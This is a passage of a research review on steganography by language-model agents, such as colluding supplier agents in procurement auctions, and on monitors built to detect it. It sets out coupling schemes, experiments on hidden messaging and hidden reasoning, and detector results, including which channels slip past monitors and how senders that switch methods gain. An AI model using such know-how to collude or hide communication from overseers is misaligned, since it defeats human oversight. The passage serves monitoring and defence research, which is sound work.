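Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) showed how to send as much information as possible through such a scheme with a language model. The sender first encrypts the payload with a key it shares with the receiver, which makes every string of bits equally likely. It then uses a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs payloads with texts without changing the overall frequency of either. Suppose a bid can end with any of four sentences, which the agent normally uses 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. A coupling could pair the 40% and 10% sentences with the bit 0 and the other two with the bit 1. To send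 0, the agent picks the 40% sentence four times in five and the 10% sentence otherwise. Since 0 and 1 are equally common, every sentence keeps its usual frequency, and the receiver gets a full bit.

Many couplings leave the frequencies unchanged. The best one for the sender has the lowest joint entropy, because the information the text gives about the payload equals the payload's entropy plus the text's entropy minus their joint entropy, and the first two are fixed. For the agent that answers "yes" 95% of the time, coupling one encrypted bit to one answer delivers only 0.05 bits, but with no divergence. A long payload spread over many answers could approach the ceiling of 0.29 bits per answer.

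These schemes require exact knowledge of the cover distribution. Suppose the agent believes it ordinarily answers "yes" 95% of the time, but the true figure is 94%. A coupling built on the wrong figure diverges from the true distribution by about 0.001 nats per answer, or about one nat over a thousand answers. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* concludes that perfectly secure schemes for complex media such as images are unlikely ever to exist, because neither the sender nor the monitor knows the source perfectly. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, also treats every practical scheme for digital media as imperfect.

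Text from a language model is a better fit because the model calculates the probability of each possible next token. If an agent's innocent messages are samples from a known model with a known prompt, the sender has their exact distribution. But the sender also needs to control how the tokens are chosen, and an agent that simply writes text can't do that. A tool-using agent could run a second, smaller model to write its stego text, but that text would match the smaller model's distribution rather than the agent's own.

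The monitor has a similar difficulty, because to collect samples of a language model's innocent reasoning, an evaluator must already know which samples are innocent (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*). Ordinary reasoning also varies a good deal between models and training methods. The limits on detection still hold, but nobody can calculate them because the divergence is unknown.

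The agents also need a shared key to encrypt their messages. Without encryption, a ring that usually names the same supplier would use some sentences more often than normal, and a monitor with the same model could decode the messages. Perfect security requires a key as long as all the payloads combined. With a short, reused key, security depends on the monitor's computing time, as in the definition by Hopper and colleagues. Perfect security can also reduce capacity. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* shows that the capacity cannot exceed that of the corresponding public watermarking problem, in which the sender doesn't have to keep the distribution unchanged.

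The receiver's behavior can reveal a hidden message even when the text has zero divergence. In the prisoners' problem, the warden might learn nothing from the letters and still see both prisoners arrive at the same wall at midnight. Anwar and colleagues use this by comparing how much a message helps its intended receiver with how much it helps a similar model that lacks the code. An operator could also check whether one supplier's bids track information that only another supplier had. A bound based on the text alone does not apply to these monitors, because they observe more than the text.

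### Is there a rate below which detection fails?

In August 2026 Ghanem proposed a "detection-capacity frontier", in which each false-positive rate has a threshold, r*, measured in hidden bits per round. A monitor that sees only the agents' outward behaviour would do no better than chance below r*, but detection would be feasible above it. If he is right, an operator could measure r* and know how much hidden traffic might be getting past the monitor.

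Ghanem correctly starts from the fact that every monitor's true-positive rate approaches its FPR as the divergence approaches zero. This follows from the inequalities and needs no assumption about language models. The inequalities don't relate the divergence to the number of hidden bits, so Ghanem assumes that a higher rate generally forces a larger divergence. For the details, he relies on work by Moulin and O'Sullivan on how much information a sender can hide within a limit on distortion. Distortion measures how much the sender alters a cover, not how well a monitor can tell two distributions apart. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* notes that Moulin and O'Sullivan did not study perfectly secure schemes or derive a formula for steganographic capacity.

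How detection changes at low rates depends on the link. If the sender has a perfectly secure scheme, the divergence is zero up to the scheme's capacity, and a real threshold exists there. If the divergence grows with the square of the rate, it is above zero at every rate above zero. Detection then gets gradually harder as the rate falls, but with enough rounds a monitor that knows both distributions will detect any fixed rate above zero, so the long-run threshold is zero.

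An operator could still define a practical threshold for an auction of a given length. If k is again 0.005 nats, and the ring counts as safe when no monitor can catch it more than 5.1% of the time at an FPR of 0.1%, then the ring can use up to 0.047 nats in total. It is therefore guaranteed to be safe at 3.1 bits in a single round, 0.44 bits a round over fifty rounds, or 0.10 bits a round over a thousand. A threshold means very little unless it is quoted with the number of rounds and the tolerated detection rate.

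The claim that detection is feasible above r* has weaker support. The inequalities only set upper limits on what monitors can do, so they cannot prove that any monitor will succeed. A large divergence means a good test exists, but a monitor may not be able to find it without the code. This also undermines Ghanem's suggestion that r* is an upper limit on the hidden traffic that could have passed undetected, which holds only if monitors reliably catch everything above r*.

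By Ghanem's own definition, giving agents tools should raise r*, though he argues that it lowers r* and shrinks the region where detection works. Tools give the sender more places to hide the same number of bits, so each carrier needs a smaller change and the divergence falls. The sender can then send at a higher rate before a monitor catches it. Ghanem is probably still right that tools make detection harder.

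If the divergence is the sum of separate contributions from each message, a monitor that sees a random half of the messages has on average half the evidence. Ghanem calls this a cautious estimate when messages are positively correlated, arguing that it overstates the monitor's evidence. But it can also understate that evidence. If a ring sends every message twice, a monitor that sees one copy of each has all the evidence rather than half.

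His proposed detector relies mainly on the statistical dependence between what an agent writes and who wins the round, which he treats as an estimate of the divergence. But the dependence and the divergence can differ. If the ring encrypts each payload with fresh key material, its text is statistically independent of the chosen winner to anyone without the key, whatever the divergence. Honest bids can also predict the winner, because the lowest price wins in most procurement auctions.

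Ghanem labels all the numbers in his results tables as placeholders, so they are not evidence for or against the frontier. To test the frontier, an experimenter would have to vary the payload, measure the delivered bits and the detection rate on the same messages, and repeat this for auctions of different lengths.

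## Experiments that measure decoding and detectability together

Nobody knows the divergence for a working agent, so experimenters give a model a payload, have it write an ordinary-looking text, and record both what a receiver decodes and how a monitor judges the text. Researchers have run these tests since 2023, but they count payloads and score monitors so differently that the results are hard to compare.

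### First measurements, 2023 and 2024

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives when a second model rewords the text. They built the encoders by hand, mostly on top of GPT-4, reasoning that a defence that works against these should also work against a model's own attempts. The encoders hid random messages in answers to everyday requests and maths questions. When the model worked from instructions, the messages ranged from 4 to 30 bits. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each answer before it reached the decoder.

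The bit count uses the share of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly and treats every other message as pure noise. This makes Fano's inequality an equality, so the result is a lower bound on the delivered bits. Before paraphrasing, some encoders delivered several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterwards, nearly all of them delivered fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. For comparison, a small Llama 2 chat model's answers to the everyday requests had about 783 bits of entropy each.

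In a related experiment, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to open its answers with one of 18 stock sentences, each standing for the year of an American presidential election. The choice of sentence carries at most 4.2 bits, but the model could use it as a note to itself while working out a user's politics. Its answers then matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly.

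GPT-3.5 also rated how suspicious each answer looked, and answers rated above the middle of the scale were penalised. The encoder with the largest payload produced blatantly suspicious answers, but a version that avoided them still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser without any penalty. If the receiver and the paraphraser each spot an n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other, the message gets through when the receiver spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the channel delivers n·q(1 − q) bits on average. For a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits, even though the paraphraser catches nine messages in ten. This estimate depends heavily on independence, since nothing gets through if both spot exactly the same messages.

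Motwani and colleagues put an overseer between the sender and the receiver. The sender had to hide a random word in a paragraph about an unrelated subject. The sender and receiver both had a recent Wikipedia passage that the overseer did not have. A run counted as a success only if the receiver found the word and the overseer did not.

| Model | Undetected successes |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9% |
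| Llama 2 70B | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 26% |

Scoring both outcomes on the same message was the right choice, but a single combined score hides how each side performed. GPT-4's 26% could mean that the receiver always found the word and the overseer found it 74% of the time, or that the receiver found it only 26% of the time and the overseer never did. Converting the 26% into bits also requires knowing how many words the sender could choose from. A word chosen from 1,000 carries about ten bits, and one chosen from 50 carries fewer than six.

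The overseer's task was also unlike a real monitor's. In the published example, the overseer was told that the message contained a secret word and only had to name it. It could not raise a false alarm on an innocent message, so the test gives no FPR. The secret word was "jellyfish", hidden in a paragraph about a musician that kept mentioning sea creatures, and the overseer answered with the musician's name. A more careful reader would probably have found the paragraph odd, so the 26% figure may reflect the overseer's weakness as much as the sender's skill.

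Motwani and colleagues also tested the skills separately. GPT-4 and a copy of itself settled on the same simple encoding scheme 56% of the time without communicating, while no other model exceeded 12%. For complex schemes, GPT-4's rate fell to 16%, the same as Llama 2 7B's. GPT-4 could carry out standard encryption only with a code interpreter, and it could compute the best coupling only in the smallest case, with two options on each side. So in 2024, a model working alone was far from able to carry out the schemes with zero divergence.

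That year Mathew and colleagues, in *Hidden in Plain Text*, examined whether training could produce hidden messages without anyone supplying a code. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, cite it as showing that hidden messaging can emerge when reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting past a monitor. *Hidden in Plain Text* provides evidence about how the behaviour might arise, which a prompted test can't.

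### Frontier models under instruction

Zolkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, tested newer models on two tasks. In hidden messaging, the model receives a payload and hides it. In hidden reasoning, it must solve one problem inside a text that seems to be about another. Schulz and colleagues describe the results as positive for messaging but weak for reasoning, where the best case was tracking one yes-or-no value through a few changes. Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce that case and concluded that it probably wasn't hidden reasoning. Karpov and colleagues (2025), in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, compared prompted and trained models and looked at whether an explicit algorithm helps.

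*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 28 models on a simpler task. Each had to answer an everyday question while encoding a sequence of digits in the first letters of its sentences. A copy of the same model served as the monitor. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at the shortest length, four digits. It got the whole sequence right in 54% of 110 trials, and on average 92% of the digits were correct. That average fell to 78% at eight digits, 29% at sixteen and 12% at fifty.

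The 54% and the 92% can't both be based on the same four digits. A failed trial has at most three of the four digits right, so if 54% of trials succeeded, the average accuracy per digit could not be higher than 88.5%. Perhaps a trial also counted as a failure when the model added extra letters after the digits.

Counting digits also overstates the payload. Four freely chosen digits carry 13.3 bits, but the sequences were evenly spaced and rising, like 1, 2, 3, 4. Only twelve such sequences of four single digits exist, so each carried 3.6 bits. A later version of *NEST*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, covers 34 models and reports that Opus 4.5 encoded every eight-digit sequence of single digits perfectly. If those sequences were also evenly spaced and rising, only three were possible, so each carried 1.6 bits. The result still shows that the model can place eight letters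 correctly while writing about something else.

GPT-5 models scored below GPT-4.1 on average, but Karpov notes that they also refused more often, so a low score can reflect unwillingness as well as inability. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused and then partly encoded the sequence anyway. Evaluators should report refusals separately but still count them in the total.

Schulz and colleagues give the clearest picture of current models, because they measured encoding accuracy and suspicion together for each combination of model and code. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Each model hid ten symbols, each with five possible values, in the one or two sentences that opened its reply to a real user's query. The payload was 23 bits if all values were equally likely. The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each opening from 1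 to 10 for content that did not seem to serve the user's request, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or below as covert.

Several combinations were both accurate and covert for plain messaging, which is all that colluding suppliers need, but almost none were for reasoning. The models encoded the first few steps of the hidden calculation correctly and then did no better than chance, which suggests that they had worked out those first steps internally and were copying them into the text.

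The covert ratings are more impressive if the monitor is good at detecting codes. Schulz and colleagues checked that GPT-5-mini rates benign text as inconspicuous and blatant insertions as suspicious. But most of the codes used formatting details such as spacing and capital letters, and a simple program that compares spacing with that of normal replies might detect what a language model overlooks. A mean rating also doesn't show the spread. Openings that average 2.5 might all score close to that, or a sixth of them might score 10.

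Training changed the effort required more than it changed the pattern. Schulz and colleagues trained a mid-sized Qwen model with rewards for accurate encoding and penalties for arousing suspicion. It learned to hide five given bits almost perfectly within about a hundred steps. When it also had to compute the bits, it stalled at 69% accuracy after 760 steps. If accuracy had been 69% at every position, the text would have delivered about 0.5 bits. But the first position was correct and the last three were close to chance, so the second must have been right about 95% of the time. With the same average accuracy, the text therefore delivered around 1.7 bits, about three times as much.

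The exception was a packing problem, in which the model tries several selections of items and keeps the best. The choice of which selections to try is arbitrary, so it can carry information. GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 steps of a hidden calculation this way without an error, and got the final answer right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. None of the other eight models managed this. Schulz and colleagues point out that agents' working records contain many such arbitrary choices, including variable names in code. The study's most intensive training used models below the frontier, so the results may understate what the strongest models could learn.

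In all these tests, the experimenter supplied a code or asked the model to design one. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that in some pairs of agents, a confidential finding reached the receiver without a codebook, although the agents had been told not to disclose it and a monitor read every message. Over repeated rounds, the receiver learned to infer the finding from the sender's routine updates. To measure that leak, an experimenter has to compare the experienced receiver with one that has never dealt with the sender.

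### Whose decoding is it?

A recovery rate measures the sender and receiver together, so it can be misleading about either one. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately on 7,200 texts from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model tried to hide short phrases using six encoding rules, then decoded its own texts. A separate program, given the intended phrase, checked whether each text contained it.

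Gemini recovered 89% of its own messages, Claude 59% and GPT 53%. In 168 texts the program found a message that the model had missed, so a failure to decode doesn't prove that a text contains no message. The models also didn't always use the expected forms. The program at first found messages in 49.4% of GPT's texts and 42.8% of Gemini's. Tailor and colleagues then added checks for patterns in word lengths and first letters that they had noticed in the texts, which raised Gemini's figure to 71.0% but GPT's only to 49.8%. The added checks matched none of 1,500 texts paired with unrelated phrases, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidence.

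The number of messages recovered depended heavily on the receiver. From the same 158 texts, which used one of the word-length patterns, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. A monitor built on Claude would have missed almost all of them, and an evaluator who tests only one decoder may conclude that a working channel is broken.

The receiver also sometimes returned letters that the text did not contain. Tailor and colleagues edited texts so that the hidden phrase changed by a single letter. Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the edited one in only four. For example, it returned "media molds us" when the text spelled "meeia molds us". When they replaced the phrase completely, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the text, but it appears to have corrected unlikely spellings. A receiver trained on English could guess many of the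 letters in a common English phrase, so crediting every letter overstates the delivered bits, a problem that random payloads avoid.

### A sender trained for the purpose

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a language model trained to hide random 128-bit secrets in its output at roughly 1.8 bits per token. A classifier given features of the text separated this output from ordinary output with an AUROC of 0.62. Another classifier, given the full output logits (the scores used to calculate the probability of each possible next token), reached 1.00.

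The receiver got 12.8% of the bits wrong. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the text, using 13 prompts that ranged from light edits to complete restructuring, the error rate rose to 48.7%. If errors are independent and equally likely for 0s and 1s, the capacity formula for a binary symmetric channel gives the number of bits delivered.

| | Before paraphrasing | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-error rate | 12.8% | 48.7% |
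| Delivered bits per payload bit | 0.45 | 0.0005 |
| Delivered bits per 128-bit secret, independent errors | 57 | 0.06 |
| Delivered bits per 128-bit secret, if some arrive intact and the rest are noise | 94 | 3.2 |

At a 12.8% error rate, more than half of the information is lost. If errors are independent, a secret would arrive intact about once in 40 million attempts, so the sender would need an error-correcting code and more than twice as many tokens.

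The figures for independent errors are lower bounds, because the payload is random and any other error pattern with the same error rate conveys at least as much information. The last row of the table shows how much more is possible. An error rate of 48.7% would also result if 2.6% of the secrets arrived perfectly and the rest were noise. The channel would then carry an average of about 3.2 bits per secret instead of 0.06, and an occasional password would leak in full. At about four characters per token, those averages equal 11 and 0.2 bits per kilobyte, and the 3 bits that Roger and Greenblatt found falls between them. An exact-recovery rate would distinguish the two cases.

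The abstract doesn't make clear whether the 1.8 bits per token is gross (payload bits sent) or net (payload bits delivered). The word "encodes" in the abstract fits a gross rate. In that case each secret takes about 71 tokens, and the net rate is 1.8 × 0.45, or about 0.8 bits per token. If 1.8 were the net rate, the model would have to encode about four payload bits in each token, which seems unlikely because most text has so little entropy. The gross reading is safer, so 0.8 is the figure to compare with other channels.

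Stego text that a classifier detects with an AUROC of 0.62 is hard to detect but not perfectly secure. The divergence must be at least 0.03 nats per text, more than six times the figure in Ghanem's example. The AUROC doesn't determine how many stego texts the classifier catches at a low FPR. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, it catches about 3% of stego texts at an FPR of 1% and about 0.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. If instead about 24% of the stego texts contain an obvious flaw and the rest look normal, it could catch that 24% with no false positives.

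Keeping records would help the operator a good deal. In the bell-curve case, if the texts are independent, a monitor that combined the scores of fifty texts from each sender would catch about half of such senders at an FPR of 0.1%. By then, each sender would have delivered at least 2,800 bits.

Only whoever runs the model can use the detector that scored perfectly on logits. A company can log the logits of its own agents, but a procurement platform that receives bids from suppliers' agents sees only the text. The company could therefore detect a channel with near certainty, while the platform would do little better than guessing on the same channel.

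### The same messages for both scores

A sender can usually gain accuracy by making its code more obvious. An experimenter who measures accuracy on one batch of texts and detection on another may therefore describe a sender that is more accurate and harder to detect than any real one. In Schulz and colleagues' results on hidden reasoning, some combinations of model and code were accurate and others were covert. Reporting the best accuracy next to the best suspicion rating would suggest a serious threat, even though almost no combination achieved both on the actual texts.

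Even with matched batches, the average decoding and detection rates are not enough. Suppose an agent hides a payload in each of 100 bids, the receiver decodes 50 of the payloads, and the monitor flags 50 of the bids.

| | Decoded and not flagged |
|---|---|
| The monitor flags exactly the bids that the receiver can decode | 0 |
| Decoding and detection are independent | 25 |
| The monitor flags exactly the bids that the receiver cannot decode | 50 |

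The ring cares about this number, and the averages are consistent with anything from 0 to 50. The first pattern is plausible if strong signals help both the receiver and the monitor, and the last if clumsy encoding produces odd text that nobody can decode. An experimenter can find out which pattern holds only by recording, for every message, whether it was decoded and whether it was detected. Dimgba and Williams do this in their tests of defences, following each message from encoding to recovery.

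Paraphrasing raises a similar problem. As Tailor and colleagues point out, a drop in recovery after an intervention may mean that it removed the message or only made decoding harder. If the trained sender's receiver learned to decode only unaltered text, a receiver trained on paraphrases might have an error rate below 48.7%. The two AUROCs correspond to the 12.8% figure, and the abstract doesn't show whether a monitor could still recognise the text after paraphrasing.

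### What two studies need in common

Two experiments become comparable once both report a handful of numbers:

- the possible payloads and how likely each one was, which gives the payload in bits;
- the delivered bits per message and the exact-recovery rate, with refusals and failed encodings left in the total;
- the length of the messages in tokens, and how many of them the monitor judged together;
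- the true-positive rate at a stated FPR, measured on those messages and on innocent ones written for the same task;
- what the monitor could see and what it knew about the code.

Leaving out any one of these can leave a result open to very different readings. Suppose a study reports "65% accuracy" on 24-bit messages. If 65% of the messages arrive intact, each message delivers at least 14.7 bits of information on average. If 65% of the individual bits are correct and the errors are independent, each message delivers 1.6 bits.

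The experiments so far use the following measures.

| Study | Payload | Decoding measure | Monitor | Detection measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger and Greenblatt | 4 to 30 bits in prompted schemes | Capacity estimated from exact recovery | GPT-3.5 | Suspicion from 0 to 1 |
| Motwani and colleagues | One word | Receiver names the word | An overseer model | Overseer fails to name the word |
| Karpov | 4 to 50 digits in sequence | Share of sequences and of numbers correct | A copy of the sender's model | Whether the text evades it |
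| Schulz and colleagues | Ten five-valued symbols | Share of symbols correct | GPT-5-mini | Suspicion from 1 to 10 |
| *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* | 128 random bits | Bit-error rate | Two trained classifiers | AUROC |

All five can't be plotted on the same axes of detection against delivered bits, because none of the detection measures is a true-positive rate at a stated FPR. A suspicion rating of 3 out of 10 has no fixed relation to an AUROC of 0.62, and neither corresponds to an overseer's failure to guess a word. The averages don't allow a conversion, but the original records might if they include each message's score and the scores of innocent texts.

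Other studies measure only decoding or only detectability. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) measures how many payload bits a decoder recovers from a model's written reasoning, with each strategy in use carrying one bit per rewritten step. The experimenters did not build a detector, so they did not measure detectability.

Specialists in text steganography have come closer to plotting detectability against capacity. In *Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, Gaure, Koffas and colleagues measured security against capacity for Llama-7B and GPT-2 and concluded that high practical bit rates are unlikely. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports bits per token, divergence and a trained detector's accuracy together, grouped by capacity from 2 to 6 bits per token. But if half the texts in the detector's test set contain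 hidden messages, an accuracy of 60% could mean that it catches 20% of them with no false alarms, or that it catches all of them but also flags 80% of innocent texts. Only the first detector would be useful on a platform where most messages are honest. The bit rates in these papers also come from software that controls the choice of each token, so they don't show what an agent could do by writing alone.

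## Experiments on detectors of hidden text

Dimgba and Williams report a true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate for each encoding, measured against clean replies to the same prompts. The other experiments do not report this. Their tests also show how well a defence works if it acts only after an alarm.

### How a text detector works

Hiding a message sometimes requires choosing an otherwise unlikely word. A second language model can detect this by calculating each token's probability given the preceding text. *StegoGuard-LM* uses two small open models, with two and three billion parameters, for this scoring. Each model supplies five numbers per reply: the average log-probability of the tokens, the perplexity (the same average expressed as a number of equally likely tokens), the variation from token to token, the variation from sentence to sentence, and the share of unusually improbable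 tokens. Five more numbers compare the two models' scores. Two final numbers measure whether the reply answers the prompt and how close it is to its own paraphrase.

Logistic regression then combines the 17 numbers into one score, using weights that best separate known clean replies from known encoded ones. A separate program scans for invisible characters and raises an alarm if it finds any.

Dimgba and Williams tested the detector on each of ten topics after training it on the other nine. The clean and encoded versions of a reply can share most of their words, so a detector tested on its training topics might just recognise familiar text. They also set the threshold on the training topics, aiming for an FPR of 1%. Nine topics contain at most 144 clean replies, so the one or two highest-scoring clean replies determine the 1% threshold.

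The detector was tested on new topics, but it had trained on all three encodings and on text from both models that wrote the replies. The results therefore describe detection of known methods, which is easier than detecting unfamiliar ones.

### One detector, three channels

The main test used 104 replies, each in a clean version and three encoded ones. The encoded versions used the token-choice method, the synonym method and a method that inserts invisible characters. Over all 416 texts, the AUROC was 0.90. The table shows the AUROC for each channel and the alarms at two thresholds. The strict threshold was set for a target FPR of 1%, and the lenient one gave the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the training topics.

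| | AUROC | Flagged, strict | Likelihood ratio | Flagged, lenient | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice | 0.99 | 51 of 104 | 51 | 104 of 104 | 3.0 |
| Synonyms | 0.73 | 1 of 104 | 1 | 72 of 104 | 2.1 |
| Invisible characters | 1.00 | 104 of 104 | 104 | 104 of 104 | 3.0 |
| Clean replies | | 1 of 104 | | 35 of 104 | |

The pooled AUROC is the average of the three channels' AUROCs because each channel contributed the same number of texts. If nine in ten hidden messages had used synonyms and the rest had been split evenly between the other two channels, the same detector would have had a pooled AUROC of 0.75.

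The likelihood ratio, which is the true-positive rate divided by the FPR, is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that a message is present. At the strict threshold, an alarm multiplied the odds of a token-choice message by 51. It did not change the odds of a synonym message, because the detector flagged one synonym text and one clean text. The detector still ranked a synonym text above a clean one 73% of the time.

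If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.73 would have meant about seven synonym texts above the threshold instead of one. The detector's advantage must therefore have been mostly in the middle of the range. That makes sense if swapping a word or two raises a reply's score slightly, while clean replies differ from one another by much more. Later in the experiment, at the lenient threshold, nine of ten versions of the detector flagged a clean answer about time management for graduate students. All ten flagged it after changing "crucial" to "important" hid one bit in it, so most of the flags were not due to the hidden bit.

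All the ratios at the strict threshold depend on a single false alarm. A second would have halved them, and the data are compatible with a true FPR from 0.02% to about 5%. The exact value of 51 is therefore unreliable, but the contrast between the channels is reliable because both were measured against the same clean replies.

More training on synonyms would probably not have helped. Dimgba and Williams also fitted a separate detector to synonym texts alone, using the same features and 108 pairs of texts, and its AUROC was 0.74. In the main detector, the token-probability features alone reached an AUROC of 0.891, and adding the other seven features raised it only to 0.897. A better synonym detector probably needs different evidence, such as a record of which synonyms an agent normally uses.

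The token-choice result probably overstates how well the detector works. The encoder was simple and left odd spellings in the text, and the replies came from open models with seven billion parameters. A scheme that preserves the ordinary distribution would leave little for these features to detect. The result also covers only the 104 of 160 replies in which all three encodings succeeded.

Three-quarters of the test texts contained a hidden message, which inflates some of the scores. The detector's F1 was 0.89, but flagging every text would have scored 0.86. At the strict threshold, 156 of 157 alarms were real, a precision of over 99%, but precision would be lower on a platform where most messages are honest. The imbalance probably also explains the lenient threshold, because false alarms barely lower F1 when clean texts are scarce. The true-positive rates, FPRs and likelihood ratios don't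 depend on the mix, so they are the figures to use for other settings.

### When the defence waits for an alarm

A detector is often paired with a second program that rewrites flagged text to destroy any hidden message. Dimgba and Williams ran the rewriting program once on every text, then counted the outcomes that each rule for when to use it would have produced.

| Rule for rewriting | Token-choice messages broken | Synonym messages broken | Clean replies changed |
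|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| After a lenient alarm | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| After a strict alarm | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriter broke 103 of the 104 synonym messages when it always ran, but only one when it waited for the strict alarm. Improving the rewriter would not have helped in the second case, because the other 103 messages never reached it. With the lenient threshold, the rewriter recovered most of the protection but altered a third of the clean replies.

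At the strict threshold, more synonym messages than token-choice messages got past the detector (103 against 53), but the token-choice messages carried more hidden data. They carried at least 56 bits each, or at least 2,968 bits in total, while the synonym messages carried at most four bits each, or 412 in total. Token choice was therefore the more dangerous channel for leaking passwords, even though its detector had an AUROC of 0.99. Naming the winner of an auction takes only a few bits, so synonyms would be enough for that.

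Keeping records across messages would help an operator catch token-choice senders. If alarms on different messages are independent, only about 3% of these senders would get five messages through without raising one. A synonym sender would still raise alarms about as often as an honest agent, however long the operator watched.

Dimgba and Williams also tested a sender that switched channels whenever a message failed to arrive. The test used 48 of the replies, the lenient threshold and four rounds. Senders that never changed method delivered 10 bits a round in total. Those allowed to switch delivered 19 bits a round from the second round on, because the 24 that had started with token choice all failed and moved to synonyms. The gain came from only six of the 48 replies and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It is still in the direction expected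 from the per-channel rates, because a sender that gets feedback will tend to end up on the channel with the weakest defence.

The harm to honest users is harder to judge. In the four-round test, the rewriter changed 16 of the 48 clean replies, or a third. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, the rewritten replies averaged 0.96 against their originals. The average over all 48 was 0.99, but that includes the 32 unchanged replies. The model that did the rewriting also produced the similarity scores, and the measure can't show whether a price or a contract term survived. A procurement platform would need to check that before rewriting honest bids.

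### New text and new encodings

A detector is trained on clean and encoded samples, and either kind can differ from the data it is later used on. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2019) describes both problems for images. In cover-source mismatch, the innocent images differ from those in training, for example because they come from another camera. In stego-source mismatch, the way data is hidden differs, for example in the size of the payload.

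A good detector can perform much worse when the images come from a different source or the hiding algorithm changes. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) found that leading image detectors fell to about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, when the test images came from a different collection. *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for Image Steganalysis with Shared Normalization* (2017) trained a detector on one hiding algorithm and tested it on three others with the payload held constant. Changing the algorithm reduced the detector's performance more than changing the payload did.

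In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a broad transfer test on text. They fine-tuned Llama-7B, now an old model, to answer whether a sentence contained a hidden message, using film text encoded by one method and tweets encoded by another. They then tested it on five text sources, with 1,000 clean sentences from each. The table shows the results for arithmetic coding, the method used on the film text in training.

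| Text source | In training | Clean sentences flagged | Encoded sentences flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film text | Yes | 5.3% | 93.5% | 18 |
| Tweets | Yes | 21.7% | 77.0% | 3.5 |
| News | No | 12.4% | 74.4% | 6.0 |
| Commonsense | No | 22.5% | 71.0% | 3.2 |
| Aclimdb (film reviews) | No | 3.3% | 92.0% | 28 |

With the same detector and settings, the FPR varied almost sevenfold between sources. An operator who had measured 5.3% on film text and then applied the detector to news would have had more than twice as many false alarms as expected. Training on a source did not guarantee a low FPR there, as the tweets show, and the FPR could be low on a new source that resembled a training source. Length probably explains part of the pattern. In an earlier test by Bai and colleagues, accuracy was below 80% on sentences of fewer than 10 tokens and at least 90% on those of more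 than 20. The average tweet had about 11 tokens, and short notes attached to bids would also be difficult to classify.

New encodings seemed to matter less. On film text, the detector flagged 90% of sentences from one method absent from its training and 76% from another, called Discop. The 76% is suspiciously high, because Discop is designed to produce text with the same statistical distribution as the model's ordinary writing, which should make the two impossible to tell apart. But the clean sentences in this test were written by humans, while the encoded ones came from a language model, so the detector had probably learned, at least in part, to tell machine writing from human writing. On a platform where agents write all the bids, it might flag honest bids as well as dishonest ones. *StegoGuard-LM* is a fairer test for agents, even though its scores are lower, because its clean replies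 came from the same models as its encoded ones.

Neither experiment shows how a detector performs on a new encoding when the innocent text is also machine-written. Training the detector on two of the *StegoGuard-LM* channels and testing it on the third could give a first answer.

Claims that a new encoding is undetectable have a similar weakness, because they often rest on tests against old detectors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 ways of hiding messages in text and 60 ways of detecting them. The five detectors that developers of new encodings use most often all date from 2019 or 2020, and only five of the 60 can use large language models. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, TS-CSW, one of the five most used, was right 68% of the time on film text with arithmetic coding, while a fine-tuned Llama was right 89% of the time.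 An encoding that gets past the usual five may therefore still be easy to detect. Yan and colleagues list unrealistic security evaluations and the lack of a common benchmark among the field's open problems.

An evaluator can sometimes tell that a detector is unreliable on a set of test images. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías hide an extra random message in every test image and pass the results to a second classifier, which they trained to tell images with one message from images with two. If the detector classifies an image as clean, the second classifier should find one message after the extra embedding. If it finds two, the results conflict and at least one is wrong. Conflicts were much more common when the test images came from a different collection than the training images. The number of conflicts also gives an estimate of the detector's error rate, assuming that it guesses on the images it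 can't handle and so gets half of them wrong. The check needs no labelled test images, but the evaluator must know the hiding algorithm and roughly how much it hides. If adapted to text, the check could warn about unfamiliar innocent text, but not about an encoding that nobody has thought of.

### Probes on internal activations

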